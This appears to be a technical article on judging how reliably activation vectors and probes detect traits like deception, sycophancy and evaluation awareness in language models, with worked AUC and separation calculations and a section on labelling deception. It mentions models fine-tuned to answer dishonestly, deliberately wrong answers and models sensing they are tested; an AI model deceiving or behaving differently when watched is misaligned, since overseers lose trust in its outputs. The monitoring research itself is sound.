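# Judging how reliably activation vectors detect behavioural traits in language models

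## Activation vectors and what it means to detect a trait

A language model produces text one small piece at a time, and for each piece it computes thousands of intermediate numbers called activations. An activation vector is a direction in the space of activations, chosen so that activations lie further along it when a particular trait is present. A trait here means a behavioural tendency visible in what the model writes or does, such as deception or sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users at the expense of the truth. Anyone with the vector and access to the model's internals can score a response by measuring how far its activations lie along that direction.

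Activation vectors are attractive partly because a model's text does not always reliably show what goes on inside it. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, note that the reasoning a model writes out can differ from its internal reasoning. Vectors also need only one short calculation per token, which takes far less compute than having a second model read every response. Researchers usually report a vector's quality as an AUC, the probability that a random example with the trait scores above a random example without it, or as some measure of the gap between the two groups. The conclusions such a figure can support depend on how the researchers made the vector.

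### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and gives each token a starting list of numbers, its embedding. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer contains an attention module, which brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a feed-forward network, which transforms each position by itself. Neither of them overwrites the list. Each adds its output to it, and the running total is the residual stream, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe as a channel that all the components share. For one token, leaving aside some rescaling:

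activation after layer 20 = embedding + all attention outputs up to layer 20 + all feed-forward outputs up to layer 20

An activation is the list of numbers at one layer for one token. In Llama-3.1-8B, a common research model with 32 layers, the list has 4,096 numbers. A response of 200 tokens has 200 such lists at every layer. Because attention draws on earlier tokens, the activation of a token late in a response can carry information about the user's question and any instructions before it.

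A single neuron usually doesn't track sycophancy and nothing else, because individual neurons often respond to several concepts that have no evident connection, as Barez and colleagues explain. Researchers therefore look for weighted combinations of many numbers. A direction defines such a combination by giving one weight to each number in the list. The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that networks represent features as directions. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) credits Elhage and colleagues with popularising it in machine learning in 2022.

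*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) distinguishes three senses of "linear": a simple classifier can read a concept off the activations, moving activations along a direction can push the model's output, and activations are sums of such directions. Detection needs only the first, and it can succeed where the others fail. Success also doesn't show that the direction is the only internal structure involved in a trait. Barez and colleagues give the example of refusal, where a direction that moves a model towards or away from refusing may be one of several structures that matter.

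According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), when a feature does not come in degrees, the size of the value along its direction is better understood as how strongly the input makes the feature salient. If some trait directions work the same way, a response *about* deception could score high without being deceptive.

### The extraction recipe

Many recent studies use some version of the "persona vectors" method that Chen and colleagues published in 2025. For example, *Persona Vectors in Games* (Sun and Zhang, 2026) presents a vector for altruism in Qwen 2.5-7B, an open-weight model with 28 layers.

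The method starts with a description of altruistic responses, which stress benefiting other people, often at a cost to the speaker, with nothing expected in return. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then wrote 50 moral dilemmas about matters such as charitable giving and helping coworkers. Ten different prefixes go before each dilemma, making 500 combinations. Five prefixes call for altruism, for example by asking for emphasis on helping others even at personal sacrifice. The other five call for self-interest, for example by discouraging any sacrifice that brings no clear personal advantage. These are called contrastive prompts because the instruction about the trait changes while the dilemma stays the same.

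Other studies use larger samples. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, sampled 2,400 responses for each trait, using five pairs of opposing instructions and 240 questions. The questions range from ethics and technical explanation to everyday advice, so that no single subject dominates the activations.

The choice of questions can change what the vector represents. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) built a risk-taking vector using twelve questions they had written to bring out general personality traits. Several ask about planning, deadlines and keeping track of tasks. A model playing a bold risk-taker would almost inevitably sound disorganised when answering these, while the cautious persona talked about preparation. The two sets of responses therefore differed in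 conscientiousness as well as in appetite for risk. Kocielnik and colleagues attribute this to reusing one set of questions for every trait, whereas the original method generates questions for each specific trait.

Models also do not always do what the prompt asks, so most versions include a judge, a second model that rates how strongly each response shows the trait. Sun and Zhang had GPT-4.1-mini rate every response from 0 to 100 and kept a pair only if the altruistic response scored at least 50 and its counterpart scored below 50. Kocielnik and colleagues left this step out, and they document that their average therefore included some "risk-seeking" responses that opened with the model explaining that, as an AI, it has no free time or personal experiences.

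Filtering responses with a judge doesn't help when the model refuses to produce them. When Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, tried to extract an "evil" vector from gpt-oss-20b, the model refused to write the trait-present examples, so they had none to average. If fewer than five trait-present or trait-absent responses passed the filter, Bhalla and colleagues' pipeline used the unfiltered set instead, which happened only for "evil". Readers should therefore check how many responses were used to build a vector for a harmful trait and whether those responses passed the filter.

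Next, the researchers run each surviving response through the model again, with the text fixed, and save the residual stream at every layer. They then average over the response tokens because, according to *SYNC* (2026), a persona is carried by a whole response and not by any single token. Bhalla and colleagues leave the instruction and question tokens out of the average. The instruction names the trait, so a vector that included its tokens could separate the classes by vocabulary. The instruction still has some influence on the average, though, because attention has already carried some of its information into the response.

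At each layer, the vector is the difference of means: the average activation of the trait-present responses minus the average activation of the trait-absent ones. The subtraction roughly cancels whatever the two sets share, such as the dilemmas, the language and the usual length of an answer, but it keeps every difference between them, including any that don't belong to the trait.

The recipe yields one vector per layer, so researchers have to choose which layer to use. Sun and Zhang chose layer 20 because it gave stable and interpretable effects. Bajwa and Poesio took the earliest layer with the best cross-validated AUC on their training data. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, fixed the depth in advance at about 0.44 of the network and later checked it with a sweep over ten depths. An evaluator should find out how the layer was chosen, because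 if researchers try thirty layers and report only the best, its score may be high partly by chance.

Some studies vary this method by keeping the response the same and changing the instruction before it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes generating a response once and then having the model read it twice, once after an instruction that frames the speaker as reckless and once after one that frames the same speaker as cautious. For deception, Bajwa and Poesio used true statements with the last five words cut off, preceded by an instruction to be either honest or deceptive. Because the text is identical in both conditions, its wording cannot explain a difference in activations. But the label then marks what the model was told to be, since the text is no more deceptive under one instruction than under the other.

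### Scoring a response

The projection score of an activation is its dot product with the vector: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up. Three dimensions are enough to show it. Suppose the trait-present responses have the average activation (4, 1, 2) and the trait-absent ones (2, 2, 2). The difference of means is (2, −1, 0). A new response has the average activation (5, 3, 5), so its score is

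2 × 5 + (−1) × 3 + 0 × 5 = 7

By the same calculation, the trait-present average scores 7 and the trait-absent average scores 2. The new response therefore looks like a typical trait-present one. Its third coordinate is unusually high at 5, but this doesn't affect the score because the two averages have the same value there. Zero has no special meaning on this scale, so a positive score is not by itself a sign of the trait.

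The activation (5, 3, 5) is an average over the tokens in the response. Suppose there were two tokens, with activations (6, 2, 4) and (4, 4, 6). Their separate scores are 10 and 4, which also average to 7. Turning many tokens into one number is called pooling, and mean pooling gives the same result whether one averages the activations or the scores. Last-token pooling uses only the final token, which here gives 4, while taking the maximum score gives 10. Bhalla and colleagues extracted their vectors with averages but later scored responses by the maximum, which tends to favour long responses because more tokens mean more chances of a high score.

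Pooling can also be learned. In the attention probe that Bajwa and Poesio adopted, a query vector scores every token, the scores become weights that sum to one, and a classifier takes the weighted average as input. Training sets the query vector and the classifier together.

Whether to average activations over the whole text or read them at a single token depends on where in the text the trait appears. In the sycophancy data that Bajwa and Poesio used, a user claims that Bishkek is in Germany, and the two possible replies match word for word until the name of the country at the end, so averaging over the whole reply dilutes the difference. Evidence that a conversation has high stakes may lie anywhere in it, so reading a single token risks missing most of that evidence.

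### Difference of means and logistic regression

The main alternative to subtracting averages is to train a probe, a classifier that reads activations. Most often this is logistic regression. It looks for a list of weights *w* and a constant *b* such that

1 / (1 + e^−(*w* · activation + *b*))

comes as close as possible to 1 for trait-present examples and to 0 for trait-absent ones. The weights define a direction too, and one can use them in the same dot product. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) puts the contrast simply: the difference of means depends on the centres of the two classes, while logistic regression optimises the classification of all the training activations.

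The two differ when activations vary more in some directions than in others. Suppose that, within each class in the example, the first coordinate has a variance of 4, the other two have a variance of 1, and all three are uncorrelated. A large value in the first coordinate is then weaker evidence of the trait than it seemed. The standard correction is the Fisher discriminant, which here divides each entry of the difference of means by that coordinate's variance, turning (2, −1, 0) into (0.5, −1, 0). The trait-present average now scores 1, the trait-absent average −1, and the new response −0.5. The new response previously matched the trait-present average, but it is now on the trait-absent side because most of its earlier score came from the noisy first coordinate.

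Sadeghi and Becker show that when both classes are normally distributed with the same spread, the Fisher discriminant has the highest possible AUC, and that logistic regression estimates the same direction. They also combine the Fisher discriminant and the difference of means in one formula, (*S* + λ*I*)⁻¹ × (difference of means), where *S* records how activations vary and covary within the classes and *I* is the identity matrix. A small λ corrects for this variation almost in full, while a very large λ leaves essentially the plain difference of means.

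The correction is hard to estimate in practice because activations have thousands of dimensions and datasets often have only hundreds of examples. *S* then has no inverse without a term such as λ. Probes have a related problem: with fewer examples than dimensions, logistic regression can almost always find weights that separate the training examples perfectly, even if the labels are random. Researchers penalise large weights to limit this overfitting, but the probe's direction can still depend heavily on which examples were used to train it. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) compares the results of running each method on separate halves of the same data. For English text in one small model, read at the last token, the agreement between halves was 0.86 for the difference of means and 0.52 for the probe weights. That ranking might change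 with a different penalty or with layers chosen to suit the probe.

### Four claims in one phrase

Someone who reports that a vector detects altruism may mean any of these:

1. The vector separates the examples at hand. Altruistic responses in this dataset score higher than the others.
2. It separates new examples, with questions, subjects and instructions that played no part in the extraction.
3. It responds to altruism and not to a correlate, such as a warm tone or the mere presence of an instruction to be kind.
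4. It raises useful alarms in deployment. At some fixed threshold it catches enough real cases without drowning them in false ones.

The usual score, an AUC or a separation figure on one labelled dataset, addresses the claim about the examples in that dataset but does not establish the other claims. Holding back a fifth of the examples, as Bajwa and Poesio did, guards against a direction that merely fits its training set. But the held-back examples come from the same template as the training examples, so Bajwa and Poesio base their conclusions on a different kind of data.

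More data will not reveal that a vector tracks a correlate instead of the trait itself if the new data share the old design. If Kocielnik and colleagues had asked their twelve questions a thousand times, the risk-takers would still have sounded disorganised, and a vector that tracked disorganisation would still have scored well. Low scores can also be hard to interpret. Sun and Zhang found that Qwen's responses without any prefix projected onto the altruism vector about as low as those with a self-interested prefix. They suggest that the model may be self-interested by default, or that selfishness may not lie on the same axis as altruism. In the second case, a low score would show an absence of altruism but would be weak evidence of selfishness.

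An AUC depends only on the order of the scores, but raising an alarm requires a threshold. Bajwa and Poesio observe that no single threshold is comparable between difference-of-means and logistic-regression scores, or between familiar data and data of a new kind. If all the scores are much higher on the new data, a threshold chosen on the familiar data would flag nearly everything, even if the vector still scores trait-present responses above trait-absent ones.

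## AUC and separation scores, and how to compute them

Computing an AUC by hand takes a few lines of arithmetic and shows why the result depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose a vector gives four trait-present responses the scores 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3, and five trait-absent responses the scores 0.8, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.0.

### The ROC curve and the area under it

Flagging every score above 0.5 catches three of the four trait-present responses, a true positive rate of 0.75, and wrongly flags one of the five trait-absent responses, a false positive rate of 0.20. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 catches all four trait-present responses but raises the false positive rate to 0.40. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every possible threshold. It starts at (0, 0), where the threshold is above every score, and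 ends at (1, 1), where it is below them all.

AUC is the area under this curve. With so few scores the curve is a staircase, and each trait-absent response adds one column to the area. The column is 1/5 wide, and its height is the share of trait-present responses that score higher than that trait-absent one. For 0.8 the height is 1/4, since only 0.9 is higher. For 0.4 it is 3/4, and for the other three it is 1, so the area is

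(1/4 + 3/4 + 1 + 1 + 1) / 5 = 0.80

Counting pairs gives the same result. Pairing each of the 4 trait-present responses with each of the 5 trait-absent ones makes 20 pairs. The score 0.9 exceeds all five trait-absent scores, 0.7 and 0.6 exceed four each, and 0.3 exceeds three. The trait-present response therefore scores higher in 16 of the 20 pairs, which gives an AUC of 0.80. A tie counts as half a pair, so if the 0.3 rose to 0.4 and tied with a trait-absent score, the count would be 16.5 and the AUC 0.825.

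Large datasets have too many pairs to compare one at a time, but the AUC can also be computed from ranks. When all nine scores are ranked from lowest to highest, the trait-present ones have ranks 4, 6, 7 and 9, which add up to 26. Subtracting the smallest total that four responses could have, 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10, leaves 16, and dividing by the number of pairs again gives 16/20. The 16 is the Mann–Whitney U statistic, which standard statistics software computes.

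The number of pairs also helps in interpreting a published AUC. AI Liar, one of the deception test sets that Bajwa and Poesio used, has 27 deceptive and 27 honest examples, so it has 729 pairs. Their mean-pooled difference-of-means vector had an AUC of 0.992 (confidence interval 0.97 to 1.00), which means it put about six pairs in the wrong order.

AUC needs one score per response, so the result also depends on how researchers combine the token scores. Sadeghi and Becker compared three ways of doing this for truthfulness and sentiment in three models. Taking the maximum over tokens was worse than reading the last token in all six cases, and lowered AUC by up to 0.10 on truthfulness. Averaging over tokens did slightly better than the last token for sentiment, by 0.006 to 0.015, but none of those differences was significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

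### Scores at and below 0.5

A score unrelated to the trait has an AUC of about 0.5, because in any pair the trait-absent response is as likely to score higher as the trait-present one. A score that is the same for every response has an AUC of exactly 0.5, because every pair is a tie. An AUC below 0.5 means that trait-present responses tend to score lower than trait-absent ones.

Multiplying a vector by −1 changes the sign of every score. This reverses the order of every pair except ties, which stay tied, so the AUC becomes 1 minus its original value. In the example, 0.80 becomes 0.20.

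An AUC of 0.20 therefore reflects as much information as one of 0.80, but it also indicates a problem. The extraction recipe fixes the vector's sign, so a vector that ranks new examples backwards has captured something that relates to the trait differently in the new data than in the extraction data. Reversing the vector when its test AUC is below 0.5 hides this problem and guarantees a reported AUC of at least 0.5, so even a useless vector will look slightly better than chance on average.

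Some published scores treat an AUC below 0.5 the same as one equally far above it. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) says that studies of evaluation awareness, a model's sense that it is being tested, report the largest value of |AUC − 0.5| over all layers. A published value of 0.190 for Qwen2.5-7B could therefore mean an AUC of 0.69 or 0.31. Zero is also the wrong baseline for such a score, because even a vector with no information will have an AUC slightly different from 0.5 at every layer, and the maximum selects the largest deviation.

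A probe's AUC can be much higher at the best layer than at a typical one. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), the best of 15 layers in the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 1B had an AUC of 0.86, while the average over layers was 0.56. For the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 4B, the best layer reached 0.76 and the average was 0.46, so at some layers the probe must have ranked the two classes in the wrong order more often than not.

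### Quantities called separation

AUC has one definition, but "separation" has several, whose values can differ by a large factor on the same data. The earlier three-dimensional example shows this. Its class averages are (4, 1, 2) and (2, 2, 2), so the difference of means is (2, −1, 0), and its coordinates are uncorrelated, with variances of 4, 1 and 1.

The raw gap is the mean score of the trait-present class minus that of the trait-absent class, here 7 − 2 = 5. This equals the squared length of the vector, 2² + 1², as it always does when a difference-of-means vector is scored on the data used to extract it. Scaling the vector to length 1 first gives a raw gap of √5, or about 2.24, from the same activations. If every activation doubles, the gap doubles to 10 for the original vector and quadruples to 20 for one extracted from the doubled activations. Raw gaps from different layers or models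 are therefore not comparable without some correction for scale.

The standardised gap, d′, is the raw gap divided by the standard deviation of the scores within a class. Here the variance within a class is 2² × 4 + (−1)² × 1 = 17, so d′ is 5/√17, or about 1.21. Doubling the activations doubles both the gap and the standard deviation, so d′ stays the same. When the classes have different variances, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* divides the gap by the square root of the average variance. Its formula also takes the absolute value of the gap, so a vector that ranks everything backwards can still have a high d′.

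The raw gap and d′ can rank two vectors differently. The Fisher discriminant for this example was (0.5, −1, 0). Its raw gap is 2 and its scores have a variance of 2, so its d′ is 2/√2, or 1.41. It has a much smaller raw gap than the difference of means but a higher d′.

Cosine similarity divides the dot product by the lengths of both lists, so it measures the angle between an activation and the vector. The trait-present average has a cosine similarity of 0.68 with the difference of means and the trait-absent average has 0.26, a gap of 0.42. Doubling every activation does not change these values, but the division can change the order of the scores. A response with the activation (5, 3, 5) has a projection score of 7, the same as the trait-present average, but a cosine similarity of only 0.41. Its cosine similarity is lower because its large third coordinate makes the activation longer.

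Cosine similarity also depends on where the origin is. Subtracting the midpoint of the two class averages from every activation does not change the raw gap, d′ or the AUC of the projection scores. But it moves the class averages to (1, −0.5, 0) and (−1, 0.5, 0), whose cosine similarities with the vector are 1 and −1. The cosine gap rises from 0.42 to 2, although the responses are as well separated as before. Anyone reporting a cosine gap should state whether they centred the activations first.

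The gap in judge-assigned trait scores is calculated without using the vector. In *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction* (2026), GPT-4.1-mini rated how strongly each response expressed a trait, from 0 to 100. If trait-present responses average 80 and trait-absent ones 15, the gap of 65 is evidence that the contrastive prompts changed the model's text, but a vector extracted from those responses could still be a poor detector.

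*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) also uses the term separation for other measures. Its signal-to-noise ratio divides the squared length of the difference of means by the total variance of both classes over all coordinates. In the example, this is 5/(6 + 6), or 0.42. Variation in the third coordinate lowers this ratio but does not affect the projection score. The paper also averages the cosine similarity between the vector and the activation difference of each contrastive pair, which measures whether the pairs agree on a direction.

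| Quantity | Calculation | In the example | All activations doubled, vector re-extracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gap | Difference between the classes' mean scores | 5 | 20 |
| d′ | Raw gap ÷ standard deviation of the scores | 1.21 | 1.21 |
| Gap in cosine similarity | Difference between the classes' cosines with the vector, here for the class averages | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Signal-to-noise ratio | Squared length of the difference of means ÷ total variance | 0.42 | 0.42 |
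| Gap in judge scores | Difference between the classes' mean ratings | Uses only the text | No change |

The last column applies only when every number is multiplied by the same factor. Standardising each coordinate separately, as Bajwa and Poesio did before fitting logistic regression, changes the coordinates' relative weights and can change every quantity computed from activations.

These differences affect the conclusions people draw. Bhattarai and Alhanai found that separation predicts how well a vector steers a model, while *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found no meaningful relationship across 50 behaviours. The second paper describes its separation measure as a difference in activations in one place and a difference in trait expression in another. The two results don't test the same claim, but the formula may not account for the disagreement, because the models and behaviours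 also differ.

### From d′ to AUC

When the scores in both classes follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ, d′ determines the AUC. Draw a trait-present score *X* and a trait-absent score *Y* at random. Their means differ by d′σ. The difference *X* − *Y* is also normal, with mean d′σ and variance σ² + σ² = 2σ², hence a standard deviation of σ√2. AUC is the probability that this difference is above zero. Since zero lies d′σ/(σ√2) = d′/√2 standard deviations below the mean,

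AUC = Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*. A d′ of 1 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.76, a d′ of 2 to 0.92 and a d′ of 3 to 0.98. In the three-dimensional example, the difference of means would have an AUC of 0.80 and the Fisher discriminant 0.84.

AUC can rise only slightly once d′ is large. Raising d′ from 3 to 4 increases AUC only from 0.983 to 0.998. For deception, Bajwa and Poesio found cross-validated AUCs of at least 0.996 at every layer from 11 to 20, so AUC barely differed between those layers, although the distance between the classes may have varied a good deal.

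The formula can give the wrong AUC if d′ is computed with the wrong standard deviation. Suppose the gap between the means is 2, and the standard deviation is 1 for the trait-absent scores and 3 for the trait-present scores. Dividing the gap by the trait-absent standard deviation alone gives a d′ of 2 and a predicted AUC of 0.92, but the true AUC is 0.74. Dividing by the square root of the average variance, √5, gives a d′ of 0.89 and the correct AUC. With this definition, the formula holds even when the spreads are unequal, as long as both distributions are normal.

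The formula's errors are larger when scores are far from normally distributed. If every trait-absent response scores 0, nine trait-present responses score 1, and a tenth scores 101, the AUC is 1 because every trait-present score is higher. But the extreme score raises the standard deviation so much that d′ is only 0.52, and the formula gives an AUC of 0.64. The same score raises the raw gap between the means from 1 to 11, so the raw gap overstates the separation.

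The formula can also overestimate a vector's AUC. A model may ignore the instruction in half of the responses labelled trait-present, so that these score like trait-absent ones while the other half score far higher. If the low-scoring and high-scoring groups each have a standard deviation of 1 and their means differ by 10, d′ is 1.36 and the predicted AUC is 0.83, but the real AUC is 0.75. Evaluators should compute AUC from the scores by counting pairs, which requires no assumption about the distributions. A large difference between the result and Φ(d′/√2) is a good reason to plot the scores.

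Two other measures also compare the whole distributions of scores. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is the largest difference between the two classes' cumulative distributions. In the opening example it is 0.60, the difference between the true and false positive rates at a threshold of 0.25. The overlap coefficient is the area that the two classes' density curves share, so lower is better. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* computes both alongside d′ and AUC. For normal scores with equal spread and a d′ of 2, the AUC is 0.92, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is 0.68 and the overlap is 0.32. A reader who did not know the formulas would mistake these for different results, although they all describe the same separation.

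### One AUC for several contexts

Test sets usually mix contexts, such as different questions, subjects or system prompts. The pooled AUC compares the score of every trait-present response with that of every trait-absent one, regardless of context. ("Pooled" here means combining contexts, not averaging over tokens.) The within-context AUC compares only responses from the same context.

Suppose that trait-absent responses score 0 and trait-present responses score 1 in context A, while in context B they score 2 and 3. Each context has an AUC of 1.0. If the four groups are equally large, the pooled AUC is only 0.75, because a quarter of all pairs compare a trait-present response from A, scoring 1, with a trait-absent response from B, which scores higher at 2.

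Pooling contexts can also make a useless score look good. Suppose a score gives 1 to every response from context A and 0 to every response from context B, whether or not the response shows the trait. Suppose also that 90% of the trait-present responses come from A and 90% of the trait-absent ones come from B. If we pair each trait-present response with each trait-absent one, the score ranks 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of pairs correctly and 1% incorrectly, and the other 18% are ties. Ties count as half, so the pooled AUC is 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90, but the AUC within each context is 0.5.

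With the same 90% mix, the scores 0, 1, 2 and 3 separate the classes perfectly within each context but have a pooled AUC of 0.19. Pooled AUC would therefore rank a perfect within-context detector far below one that only identifies the context. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) warns of such reversals and compares them to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every group changes when the groups are merged.

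Both errors follow from one identity:

pooled AUC = *w* × within-context AUC + (1 − *w*) × cross-context AUC

where *w* is the share of pairs whose two members come from the same context. With 240 questions and equal numbers of trait-present and trait-absent responses to each, *w* is 1/240, so the pooled AUC is almost entirely a comparison between responses to different questions.

The clearest measurements come from studies that predict success or failure instead of a trait, but AUC is computed the same way. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that attempted two programming tasks ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor that gives every attempt its task's failure rate, without looking at the attempt, has an AUC of 0.90 when the attempts at both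 tasks are pooled, but 0.5 within each task. On a corpus of 80,036 attempts, a predictor of this kind reached 0.945 pooled and 0.5 within task. Predictors that used the first five turns of each attempt reached 0.69 pooled and 0.54 within task.

*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) found the same pattern in activations. The study used 128 mathematics problems with 256 attempts at each and trained a probe to predict from the first four tokens whether an attempt would succeed. The probe's pooled AUC was 0.849, close to the published result that the study was reconstructing. On the 22 problems with enough successes and failures to compare, its within-problem AUC was 0.496. The probe had mostly picked up how hard the problem was. An activation vector for deception could similarly pick up which question was asked if some questions in the test set provoke far more deception than others.

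The effect isn't always so extreme. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) tested how well a model's certainty about its tokens predicts a correct answer. The AUC was 0.583 for pairs of responses to the same question and 0.801 for pairs from different questions. The pooled AUC was 0.799 because 99% of the pairs came from different questions, so you can't tell from it that the signal within questions is weak but real.

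A combined AUC can also hide the result on a dataset that is much smaller than the others. Bajwa and Poesio combined AI Liar with Roleplaying, a set of 371 deceptive and 371 honest examples. The vector with an AUC of 0.992 on AI Liar scored 0.654 on Roleplaying and 0.679 on the two combined. Pairs within AI Liar make up less than half a percent of the total, so the high AUC there barely affects the combined figure.

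To compute a within-context AUC, an evaluator needs several responses per context, some with the trait and some without. A context whose responses all have the same label contributes no pairs, so a dataset with one response per question has no within-question AUC, whatever its size. The evaluator must also choose how to weight the contexts. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026), which tests whether difference-of-means vectors can detect if an attempt passes, averages the AUCs over problems, whereas Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues weight each task by its number of pairs. Weighting by pairs gives Bulut's probe 0.515 instead of 0.496, which is still indistinguishable from chance.

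Which AUC matters depends on the use. A monitor that applies one threshold everywhere makes more errors when baselines differ between contexts, so the pooled AUC of 0.75 in the first example reflects a real weakness. But if the monitor has to pick out the deceptive answers to a given question, only the within-context AUC matters. In their replays, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that stopping attempts early became worthwhile only at a within-task AUC of roughly 0.84 to 0.93, while early monitors had 0.50 to 0.55. Reporting both the pooled and within-context AUC lets readers see which kind of comparison produced the result.

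### What AUC leaves out

AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't show where to set a threshold. Adding 10 to every score, or replacing the scores with their ranks, doesn't change it.

AUC averages over all thresholds, including ones no monitor would use. On arithmetic questions, Bajwa and Poesio's mean-pooled difference-of-means vector for sycophancy had an AUC of 0.80, yet it caught under 2% of sycophantic replies at a false positive rate of 1%.

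AUC also doesn't depend on how common the trait is. In the opening example, a threshold of 0.5 raises four alarms, three of them correct. If we replace each of the five trait-absent responses with 100 copies, the AUC is still 0.80, but the same threshold raises 103 alarms, 100 of them false.

AUC treats the trait as present or absent, so it cannot show whether a higher score means a stronger trait. If a mildly deceptive response scores 0.9, a severely deceptive one 0.6 and every honest one less than 0.5, the AUC is 1.0 even though the two deceptive responses are in the wrong order. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) tested a vector that reliably separated test prompts from ordinary ones, but whose scores barely predicted a judge's ratings from one prompt to the next. In four reasoning models, the rank correlation never exceeded 0.17 at any layer. An evaluator who wants to read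 the score as a degree of deception or sycophancy needs graded ratings and should compute the rank correlation between scores and ratings using only the responses that show the trait.

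## Choosing labelled examples and splitting them

An AUC measures how well a vector's scores agree with a set of labels, so its meaning depends on how the labels were assigned. If researchers label responses by the instruction the model received, a high AUC shows that the vector detects some effect of that instruction. Whether the vector also detects the trait depends on how the model responded to the instruction.

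### Four sources of labels

The easiest way to label a response is by its prompt, counting the trait as present if the prompt called for it. AI Liar is an extreme case because the user's question and the assistant's answer are identical in the honest and deceptive versions of each of its 27 scenarios. Only the system prompt, the instructions that precede the conversation, differs. Bajwa and Poesio scored only the answer's tokens, so a vector that separates the two versions has detected the system prompt's effect on those tokens' activations. In Roleplaying, the scenario and question stay the same and the answer changes. Bajwa and Poesio's training pairs resemble AI Liar's, which may partly explain why their difference-of-means vector did so much better on AI Liar than on Roleplaying.

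A judge model can catch responses that ignored the instruction, but it also makes mistakes. Yen (2026), in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, altered a year in each of 176 biographies and had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct split the text into separate claims, to test whether it would restore the year it remembered. A second model judged whether the biography supported or contradicted each claim. Under one prompt, the judge flagged ten claims, but when Yen read them, only one was a real correction. Most of the others were sentence fragments that had lost their subject. Under a prompt that invited corrections, 108 claims contained the original year, but the judge labelled only 55 of them as conflicts. A high AUC against labels like these shows that the vector agrees with the judge, but both may be reacting to the same misleading wording.

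Human reviewers can find such errors and estimate roughly how common they are by reading a sample from each class. Yen was the only reviewer, knew which claims the second model had flagged, and did not sample the claims it had accepted. A stronger check would use two reviewers who see neither the labels nor the vector's scores. Even then, people can judge flattery from the text much more easily than whether a model believed what it wrote.

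Researchers can also train a model, called a model organism, to show a behaviour, so that they know when to expect it. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) made an honest and a dishonest version of each of five models by fine-tuning one copy on correct answers and another on plausible wrong ones. In four of the five models, probes told the versions apart with AUCs above 0.9997. But a control experiment showed that fine-tuning leaves a detectable change in the activations whatever the training data contain, and this change alone gave AUCs of about 0.99 to 1.00 from the first layer. Zolfaghari found the change largely separate from the honesty signal, but the original AUCs could not have shown this. When the two classes come from different models, a probe can succeed by detecting which model produced the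 activations. Taking both classes from the same trained model removes that possibility.

### Deception labels depend on beliefs

Deception is especially hard to label because it depends on what the model believes. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to achieve some outcome. They argue that researchers currently lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception.

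It can be hard to tell whether misleading behaviour is a strategy or a reflex. An opossum that plays dead misleads predators without any idea of what they think. Similarly, a model fine-tuned to answer wrongly whenever the user is called Alice may be carrying out a trained response. Researchers can test this by varying the situation, for instance by making the user openly suspicious, and checking whether the behaviour adapts.

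Role-play makes the label doubtful for a different reason. In one prompt from MASK, an honesty benchmark, the model plays a secret service agent, and the President asks it about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied the breach, but surrounded the denial with stage directions about its posture and gaze, as if it were writing fiction. MASK would label the reply dishonest, although the model may not have been trying to mislead anyone.

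Prompts can also change beliefs. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, they found it very difficult to get Gemini to drop the claim. In MASK, by contrast, models almost always dropped their personas when asked to stop role-playing. If the prompt changed what Gemini believed about its identity, its claim to be Qwen was a sincere mistake and belongs with the honest examples.

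Smith and colleagues consider several workarounds. Researchers can label known falsehoods instead of deception, which avoids having to establish intent, but they still have to know what the model believes. A model's written reasoning sometimes includes an intention to deceive, which is usually enough to label the example as deceptive. But if every deceptive example contains such a statement, the detector may have learned to recognise only the statement. Fine-tuning changes a model's output but may leave its beliefs unchanged. Examples from ordinary use are more realistic but have more possible explanations. Detectors developed on simple cases may well generalise to strategic deception, but testing this requires labelled examples of strategic deception.

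The Harm Pressure dataset has several of these problems. Each prompt contains a multiple-choice question about dangerous science and a statement that the correct answer will help the user build a weapon. A wrong answer counts as a lie if the model answers correctly without that statement. On an early version of this data, Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong answer and then told the user it had done so on purpose, which isn't really an attempt to deceive.

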